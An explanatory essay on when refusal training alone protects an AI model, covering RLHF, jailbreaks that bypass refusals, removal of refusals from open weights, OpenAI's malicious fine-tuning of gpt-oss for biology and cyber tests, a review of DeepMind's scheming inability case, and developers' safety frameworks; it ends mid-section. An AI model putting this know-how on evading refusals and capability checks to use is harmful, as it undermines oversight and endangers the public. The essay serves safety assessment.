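# When safety training alone is enough protection for an AI model

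## What safety training does and how to reckon the risk it leaves

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably with users. Every major chatbot has gone through some version of it. Developers of the most capable models usually add other protections, such as filters that read each conversation and staff who close abusers' accounts. These protections cost money, sometimes block legitimate users, and can't be enforced on copies of a model that anyone can download. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide for which models safety training is enough.

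Some people argue that safety training alone is enough when a model is too weak to cause severe harm, when the harms it can cause are small, or when it adds little to tools people already have. Others hold that developers should never rely on training alone, because people keep finding ways around it and a developer may be wrong about what its model can do. Deciding between these views requires some knowledge of what the training does to a model and a way to estimate the harm it doesn't prevent.

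### How a text predictor learns to refuse

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a large body of text, most of it from the web. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage but does not learn a habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. A pretrained model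 simply continues the text it is given, so it has no particular tendency to either answer or refuse a request for a poison recipe.

The classic three-step method for turning such a model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write examples of good answers, then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but the text now consists of these examples.

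For the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For each pair of answers, training pushes down the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer the contractor preferred, *y_l* the other one, *r* the reward model's score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ gives about 0.88: the reward model predicts that a person would choose it 88 times in 100. The loss is small when such predictions match what people chose.

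Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, names the whole procedure and in particular its third step. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the form that Lambert gives, slightly simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

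π is the model being trained, and the first term is the average reward for its answers. π_ref is the model at the start of this step, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answers have drifted from those π_ref would give. The developer sets β, which determines how heavily drift is penalized. If π is ten times as likely as π_ref to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β.

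The penalty is there because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize the score would find answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not. But the penalty also keeps the finished assistant close to the starting model and everything that model had learned.

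RLHF does not produce refusals by itself. It moves a model towards whatever the raters reward, and for InstructGPT's training OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The team left refusals to later work.

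Refusal training supplies the missing examples and rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The developers attach a written content policy to a risky prompt and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. A second model throws out the unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune on the surviving reasoning and answers with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward for refusing when refusal is correct. (For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to favour answers that are both safe and useful.)

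Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse, but the wording of a request can determine whether it does. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that asks how to light the charge "at a distance".

Safety training also doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. The best evidence from inside a model comes from research on toxic language, which is narrower than dangerous knowledge but easier to measure. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a small and old model, with direct preference optimisation, which learns from ranked pairs of answers as RLHF does but without a reward model. Toxic output fell, but the researchers found that capabilities from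 pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and they could restore the toxic behaviour with a simple method.

Their explanation of the mechanism, which credited the change to a few "toxic neurons", has held up less well. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that such neurons explain between 2.5 and 24 percent of the effect. The rest comes from slight shifts across the whole network. The two teams agree on the point that matters for safety, which is that training changes the weights very little. The weight vectors that Yang and colleagues compared before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean no change in direction.

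These are small models, and current developers train far more heavily after pretraining than either team did. Lambert warns against treating the later stages as merely cosmetic. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for instance, raises a model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. The later stages can therefore add ability as well as teach restraint, and the toxicity studies give no evidence that teaching restraint removes ability. To keep knowledge out of a model, a developer would need some other measure, such as filtering the pretraining text.

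### Protections in the weights and around them

Refusal training is a training-level mitigation, which means it changes the model's weights, while system-level safeguards sit outside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, lists six protections that a leading developer might plausibly use, including refusal training. In its example, the developer also checks the identity of people opening accounts and runs classifiers (models that sort text into safe and unsafe) on every request and answer. It bans repeat offenders and reports the worst to the police. It pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, and every 24 hours it updates the assistant and the classifiers against newly discovered ones.

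That daily update falls partly on each side of the distinction, because it changes the weights but can reach every user only if the developer still runs the model. This requirement makes a second distinction relevant, between hosted and open-weight releases. In a hosted release, the model stays on the developer's servers and people reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can monitor how people use the model, and can change or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. A filter shipped with the weights works only while the person running the model leaves it on.

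Safety training is rarely the only protection for a hosted model, because almost any company that serves one to the public can cut off users, if only for not paying their bills. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling an offender's account, banning that person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Companies that build software on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, and OpenAI's developer documentation page *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI can cut off a single identifier after a clear violation.

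Safety training alone is enough when the developer relies on no other measure to keep risk acceptable. The test is whether the company's case for releasing the model would still hold if it switched off its filters and stopped banning people. If so, the case rests on training alone, even if other measures are running. If not, the case also depends on the filters and bans, and the company has to show that they work.

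Developers of frontier models rely on several safety measures at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a policy of relying on different measures at different stages. While a model is in training and its behaviour is less certain, the company depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. As more people gain access, it depends more on the model's trained behaviour and on system-level controls. The dispute over whether training alone is enough concerns models well below the frontier.

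### An estimate of the harm that remains

Take one class of people who would misuse a model for a particular harm, and suppose that *N* of them try in a year. Without the model, each has some chance *p*₀ of succeeding. A share *b* get past the refusals, and for them the chance rises to *p*₁. Everyone else falls back on other tools and keeps the old chance, *p*₀. The model is then responsible for *N* × *b* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) extra successes on average. Call the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ the uplift, *u*, and let *S* be the severity of one success, in dollars or lives or any other unit. Then

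**expected harm = *N* × *b* × *u* × *S***

and the total for a model is the sum over all classes of misuser.

The closest published precedent is the "uplift model" of Clymer and colleagues. With its two risk terms combined, it reads

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \big[p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\big]\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

The number of attempts *a* and the damage per success *D* correspond to *N* and *S*. The term in brackets is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant minus the chance with no assistant, for a person who invests time *t*. The integral averages this difference over *f_T*, the distribution of how much time people are willing to invest.

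That expression has no *b*. Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. Someone who would have reached a given chance of success after 100 hours with an unguarded model reaches the same chance after 100 hours plus the time spent jailbreaking. This is more realistic than a single random chance of getting past the safeguards, because whether a person gets past a refusal depends on how long that person is prepared to keep trying. The value of *b* therefore depends on both the model and the class of people using it. A single "jailbreak rate" for a model, averaged over everyone, would be useless in the formula.

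A long project can also require many successful evasions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tests filters on a model's inputs and outputs, gives a simple example of a scientific process with 50 steps that must all succeed. An unrestricted model gives a 95 percent chance of success at each step. With the filters in place, the best human attacker got full detail 60 percent of the time and about half the detail otherwise, which the calculation treats as a 50 percent chance for that step. The average is 77 percent a step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing drops from nearly 8 in 100 to about 2 in a million, a fall that the paper rounds to five orders of magnitude. The paper stresses that this calculation is a simplification, and it might not hold in practice because a person who fails at a step can usually try again. Still, a value of *b* measured on single questions may badly overstate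 the danger for long projects, though not for harms that need only one good answer.

The formula also holds *N* fixed, although an easy tool might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, and it assumes that someone the model refuses learns nothing from the exchange. Both simplifications make the estimate too low.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Casual misusers would misuse a model if it were easy, but they put little effort, money or skill into getting past a refusal. Determined adversaries are ready to use all three.

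| | *N* | *b* | *u* | *S* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Determined adversaries | 10 | 0.9 | 0.001 | $10 billion | $90 million |

The ten adversaries account for nearly all of the harm. If the developer improves its refusal training so that only 1 casual misuser in 100 gets through instead of 5, it reduces the harm by $40,000. Halving the uplift to the ten adversaries, perhaps by leaving a body of technical literature out of the pretraining data, reduces the harm by $45 million.

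The refusals do prevent harm. Without them, *b* would be 1 in both rows, so casual misuse would cause $1 million of harm and adversaries would cause $100 million. The training prevents 95 percent of the harm from casual misuse and 10 percent of the harm from adversaries, though the 10 percent is the larger saving in dollars. But $90 million of harm from adversaries remains, and a developer who finds that unacceptable can gain little more from reducing *b* unless some further measure can stop people who are willing to work to get past the refusals.

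The $90 million is the expected annual loss from a roughly 0.9 percent chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. In most years there would be no disaster, and the developer's record would look spotless.

### When the product is small

Each argument for relying on training alone depends on one term being small enough to make the whole product acceptable, even if *b* is large.

The argument from low capability is that *u* is near zero because the model cannot do what the harm requires. A model that garbles the chemistry does not help a would-be poisoner, whether or not it refuses. The argument from low severity is that *S* is small, even if *u* is not. If the worst realistic result of a jailbreak is a rude poem or a clumsy phishing email, many successes still do little harm in total. This argument can fail if *N* is large enough, since a thousand-dollar harm repeated a million times is a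 billion-dollar harm.

The argument from small added risk also concerns *u*, but for another reason. Even if the model is quite useful to a criminal and *p*₁ is high, the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ is close to zero if a search engine or a rival model already gives nearly the same chance. A developer has to test a model to show that it is incapable, but showing that it adds little risk also requires finding out what people can do without it, and that baseline changes as other tools improve.

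Whether an uplift counts as "near zero" depends on the size of the other terms. In the example, an uplift of only 0.001 produced the $90 million. To bring the ten adversaries down to the same $50,000 as the casual misusers, *u* would have to fall to about 1 in 1.8 million. No trial with a few hundred participants could detect or rule out an effect that small. For the gravest harms, the low-capability argument must therefore rest on a reason to think that the model fails at some step nobody can skip, rather than on a measured value of *u*.

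The first main objection is that nobody knows *u*. A developer estimates it from tests, but a patient stranger may later get more out of the model than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues fill in much of their own risk model by surveying experts, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards, where errors in *N* and *S* largely cancel out. It is less reassuring when someone wants to do without safeguards because the estimates multiply to a small number, since that number is only as reliable as the worst estimate in it.

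The second objection is that a release may be impossible to undo. Clymer and colleagues' safety case is for a hosted assistant that could give a criminal real help if its safeguards failed, and it depends heavily on the hosting. In one simulation, they suppose that a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. The developer has promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which leaves a margin only because the developer can still act.

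A company that has published its weights has no such month. People can strip the refusals out of their own copies, which pushes *b* towards 1 for anyone who obtains a stripped copy. *u* may rise as users learn to get more from the same files, or fall if better tools elsewhere raise *p*₀. An estimate made on release day has to hold for as long as people keep the files, and the developer cannot recall the model if the estimate proves too low.

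## The argument from low capability

If a model cannot materially help anyone cause severe harm, protecting it against that use achieves nothing. When *u* is near zero for every class of misuser, the size of *b* doesn't matter. A jailbreak cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, whether the model runs on the developer's servers or a copy runs on a stranger's laptop. A safety case based on inability is therefore threatened only by improvements in what the model can do, while one based on safeguards has to hold up against every new way of getting round them.

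Showing that a model lacks an ability is the hard part. To do this, researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer might use into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One might argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). A developer who makes an inability argument claims that the model, like the infant, is incapable of doing the harm.

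### From a named harm to a conclusion

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out the argument in detail for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first specifies an attacker, a method and a target, so that the harm is precise enough to test. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The model poses this risk if it lets that person perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. Developers can't test every combination, so they start with the scenarios that require the least skill. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

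Next, the developer breaks the harm into the tasks it requires and chooses safe tests, called proxy tasks, to stand in for them. A cyberattack requires finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, and the proxy tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. To set the pass mark, the developer estimates how non-experts and apprentices would score with only a search engine. The developer then checks that a non-expert using the model still scores below an apprentice without it.

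The developer then tries hard to make the model pass, because a model that fails may still have the ability if the testers went about it badly. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks, ideally using demonstrations by people who can do them, and to show that it still fails. To account for the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues add software tools and repeated rounds of better prompting, until further effort brings little improvement.

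Even a thorough test only measures what the model can do at the time. Users will later build better software around it, and if they have the weights they can train it further. The developer therefore needs a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing graded versions of a task, from simple exercises up to something close to a real attack. If the model manages only the simple ones, the remaining gap is the margin, and the developer has to argue that nobody will close it during the period the safety case covers. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early and very weak forerunner of ChatGPT.

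If the model fails by a wide enough margin, the developer concludes that it can't materially help with the named harm and moves on to the next one.

The cyber template relies purely on the model's inability except when it deals with novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues separate these attacks, which may be impossible to foresee, from conventional ones, which a developer can list and test for. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Both are system-level safeguards, so under the template a developer who publishes the weights needs more foresight.

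### Why refusals carry no weight

Goemans and colleagues define inability as a claim that holds "even absent any safeguards", and refusal training is a safeguard. The decisive tests use a version of the model that no longer refuses, or one that has been trained on the tasks being tested. Their findings about severe harm would hold even if the developer had never taught the model to refuse.

The argument from low capability already assumes that a model's refusals can fail, so a jailbreak that gets a weak model to attempt a nerve-agent recipe doesn't refute it. A high refusal rate doesn't support the argument either, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score on a capability test as one that doesn't know the answer. A developer who concedes that the model has the ability, and relies on its refusals instead, is making a trustworthiness argument and must show that the training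 withstands deliberate attacks.

"Training alone is enough" is thus a slightly misleading name for this position, because its defenders claim that even training is unnecessary to prevent severe harm. On their view, training is needed only for the smaller-scale harms that a weak model can still cause, such as harassment, crude scams or dangerous advice to someone in distress, though such advice can still lead to a death.

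### Where developers draw the line

An inability argument must specify how much help from a model would matter. Developers do this by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reports that the Forum's members use slight variations on one wording for biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources they could use.

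Each part of this wording affects where the threshold falls. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers have to use their own judgement. Anthropic describes the person with limited expertise as having a basic background in science or engineering, some funding and up to a year of time. A trained biologist doesn't fit that description, so a model could be useful to one and still be below the threshold. Several companies set additional thresholds for help to experts.

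The comparison with other resources is the part most likely to change over time. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. A fixed date keeps the threshold from rising as other tools improve. If the date moves, a highly capable model can stay below the threshold because rival models are just as capable. That result would show that the model adds little risk, but not that its capability is low.

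The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards. A finding that a model is *below* the threshold needs stronger support, because the developer may then do nothing more about the harm.

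### The gpt-oss release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

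Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to answer this by building the most dangerous version it could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them but kept its general abilities. Then they trained it to do harm in biology and cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to browse the web and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for it to find. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

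On a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. A developer who had tested only the released version would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this dangerous ability.

The biology results for the altered model were mixed:

| Test | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
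|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% (experts) | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (experts' consensus) | below both |
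| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | below |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges stayed within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be acceptable to someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

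The researchers also compared the altered model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The altered model scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and only one point higher on that test. The two scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The altered model matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen), although those models had not gone through the same malicious training. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

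The study carries out most of the inability argument with unusual thoroughness, but the altered gpt-oss can't have been far below OpenAI's High threshold for biology. It was roughly as capable as o3, which METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method, describes as close to that threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Nobody outside the company can tell how far below the threshold the altered model was, because OpenAI hasn't published its criteria. When METR pressed for them, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

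The biology conclusion also depended heavily on a few tests. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it captures real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because, it said, removing it would leave a major gap. The company also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols a model can't find online, and both o3 and gpt-oss scored below the experts on that test too. This result makes the conclusion more credible, but the conclusion still depends on how much the ability to debug a protocol matters to a novice attacker.

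The outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. The review had a limited brief. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether the release was wise. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. The threat model left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively and publish the result.

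Wallace and colleagues list further limits of their study. Their training dataset was small, their software tools were basic, and an attacker might train the model on biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The filtering seems to have had little effect. Gpt-oss was trained on about half as much biology material as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model, yet performed about as well on the biology tests.

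That left the lesser harms to refusal training. On OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, the unaltered gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 69 percent of the time for non-violent illegal activity, 83 percent for threatening harassment and 91 percent for instructions on self-harm. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how much damage the harms do, which tests for biological and cyber capability don't measure.

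### Missing harms and badly matched tests

An inability argument covers only the harms that the developer has named, and the developer may be wrong about what a harm requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. This argument concerns the model's own conduct rather than misuse by people, but the reasoning has the same form. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini didn't have both.

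The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they gave two examples of great damage done without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But they estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone, and one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what severe harm requires.

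A defender of this argument can reply that a model weak at everything is unlikely to excel at some harm nobody thought of. That is reasonable for a small model with consistently poor scores. It is less persuasive for a model that rivals experts in several fields, and it doesn't address damage like the CrowdStrike outage, which happened because a faulty product had too much access.

The argument can fail because of the choice of tests, even when the list of harms is complete. Failing a test shows that a model can't help with the real task only if any model that could help would pass. If the test is harder than the real task, a model can fail it and still be useful to a criminal. Gpt-oss often failed its cybersecurity tests because it managed time poorly or gave up on promising approaches too early. A human attacker working with the model could correct some of those mistakes, so having the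 model work alone may be the wrong test for that threat.

If the test is easier than the real task, a harmless model can pass it, and the developer can't complete the argument even though its conclusion is true. This error is safer, but a developer who sees model after model pass may be tempted to dismiss those tests as too easy and rely on whichever ones the models still fail. The biology results for o3 fit that pattern, though OpenAI may well have been right that answering written questions is easier than working in a laboratory. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks a model does badly on, and they suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

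*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more formal check. Researchers would place tasks on a scale of similarity and extend a proxy's results to further tasks only after it had predicted performance on similar tasks it had not been fitted to, for example with an *R*² above 0.25. A proxy that barely met this standard would explain about a quarter of the variation in performance, which is weak support for ruling out a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support in DeepMind's tests for the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

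The defenders' best answer to these objections is a wide safety margin. A proxy task doesn't have to match the real one closely if the model fails even much easier versions of it. Goemans and colleagues would set thresholds low enough that a model whose performance improved unexpectedly would still fall short of dangerous capability. They also argue that an imperfect safety case is better than the unstated reasoning it replaces, because critics can see which claim to attack. The review of DeepMind's case supports this argument, since reviewers could do it only after DeepMind had published its reasoning.

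This argument is convincing for a model far below the threshold but becomes less so as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capability "strong" for the confidence they can give and "weak" for how far they extend to more powerful systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail, and the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts from a model whose developer can no longer make such an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case that combines inability with control, and finds strong reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.

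These doubts do not apply to a model that fails the easy version of every task. The argument is weaker for the altered gpt-oss, which matched or beat experts on some tests and fell short of the threshold by an unpublished margin. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. Their developers would then need another argument for releasing them.

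## What developers' frameworks require of less capable models

A developer who concludes that a model can't materially help anyone cause a catastrophe still has to decide what protections to give it. Several companies have published safety frameworks that set out the capability thresholds they test for and the safeguards they promise at each one. These frameworks mostly describe what to do with models that cross a threshold. Their rules for models below the thresholds are short, and they differ on whether those models need any particular protection.

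### Anthropic and OpenAI

Until February 2026, when it issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and specified baseline safeguards for the weaker ones. Any model that had not reached a capability threshold had to meet the four-part ASL-2 deployment standard. Anthropic had to publish a model card (a document on the model's abilities, limits and test results) and enforce a usage policy. It had to train the model to refuse harmful requests and use automated tools to detect misuse. Where customers could fine-tune a model, it had to filter their data and check that the model had stayed harmless. It also had to give users a clear way to report dangerous outputs.

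Even a model with no dangerous capability needed the other items on that list as well as training. The standard suited hosted releases, because automated detection and checks on fine-tuning work only while the developer runs the model.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An earlier version also had Low and Medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because it didn't use them in its decisions. In August 2026, the company announced that it would rewrite the April 2025 version.

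The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to test models below the High capability level but doesn't prescribe safeguards for them. OpenAI uses other policies to ban people who abuse its hosted models. After the company concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, the framework did not bar it from publishing the weights, even without refusal training.

### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, turns the inability argument into a rule. Its Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about them. In April 2026 Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels, which mark risks that are significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, without requiring any safeguards, because the model "should not possess the capabilities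 required" to contribute substantially to such harms.

Google describes its framework's safeguards as part of its wider safety practices, and says it applies some of them, "where appropriate", before a model reaches any of the framework's capability levels. This wording allows Google to do more to protect less capable models but does not commit it to any particular measure.

Google has set one new lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for a model's ability to evade human oversight, but none for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. In those last two areas, a model goes directly from having no required safeguards to needing all the safeguards required for a critical capability.

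When a model reaches a level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and estimates the risk that would remain. A governance body within the company has to accept that risk before external release, and critical levels also require a safety case. The safeguards "may include" safety training, monitoring, account moderation, the detection and patching of jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties, but none of these is compulsory. As an example of evidence that safeguards work, Google mentions test results on a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks that together suggest attackers are unlikely to succeed. The framework therefore doesn't rule out relying on safety training alone even when a model has reached such a level, provided Google can show that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks.

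A weaker model may also receive less testing. Google commits to fully assessing each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release. For a model behind the frontier, it says only that it "may" run a quicker check, based on factors such as size, origin and general benchmark scores, to see whether the full assessment is necessary. The quicker check sensibly saves effort on a model that is poor at everything, but it could miss a small model with one unusual strength.

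Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026) has three tiers: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is in the lowest tier if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has defined for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta considers such a model safe to deploy broadly without specific safeguards against those scenarios, although it may add some as a precaution or to address other problems.

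Meta publishes more of its pass marks than most developers. For two of its three cyber scenarios, testers begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, it stays in the lowest tier. That is a fairly cautious limit. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model would reach 75 percent with only about a 13 percent chance of success on each attempt, since

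$$1-(1-0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

A model that reaches the limit in any category provisionally counts as high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it in that form until harder tests are complete. Those tests include attacking a network of several defended machines and finding serious vulnerabilities in real software. A model that fails them can return to the lowest tier. The simple challenges therefore only screen out models too weak to need the harder tests.

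Meta applies the same two-stage approach to loss of control. One early checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional familiar with the work two hours or more. If a model reaches none of the checkpoints, Meta requires no specific safeguards against loss of control.

These assessments don't depend on refusals. Meta typically tests a version of the model without its safety measures. If Meta is considering an open-weight release, it also trains the model further in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

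Meta's framework covers only what the company calls Frontier AI, so many small models never enter the process. A model qualifies if Meta used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. It also qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in one of the dangerous areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models available, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous. All other models fall under the company's general AI governance. In the framework, Meta promises a public report on tests and safeguards for each Frontier AI release, including those in the lowest tier, but makes no such promise for other models.

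For models above the lowest tier, Meta gives an example of what adequate refusal might mean. On BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under each attack in a typical collection of jailbreaks. A model could meet the second threshold and still give unsafe answers to 60 percent of the questions under attack, so *b* in the harm formula could be as high as 0.6 for a single question from someone who knows a standard jailbreak. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may demand more where the risk is greater. Still, they suggest that Meta expects some danger from a capable model to remain even when its refusals are adequate.

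### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, runs a hosted service but also publishes its models' weights, so what training can do alone is a question for nearly everything it makes. On 3 December 2026 the company released a summary of its systemic risk policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

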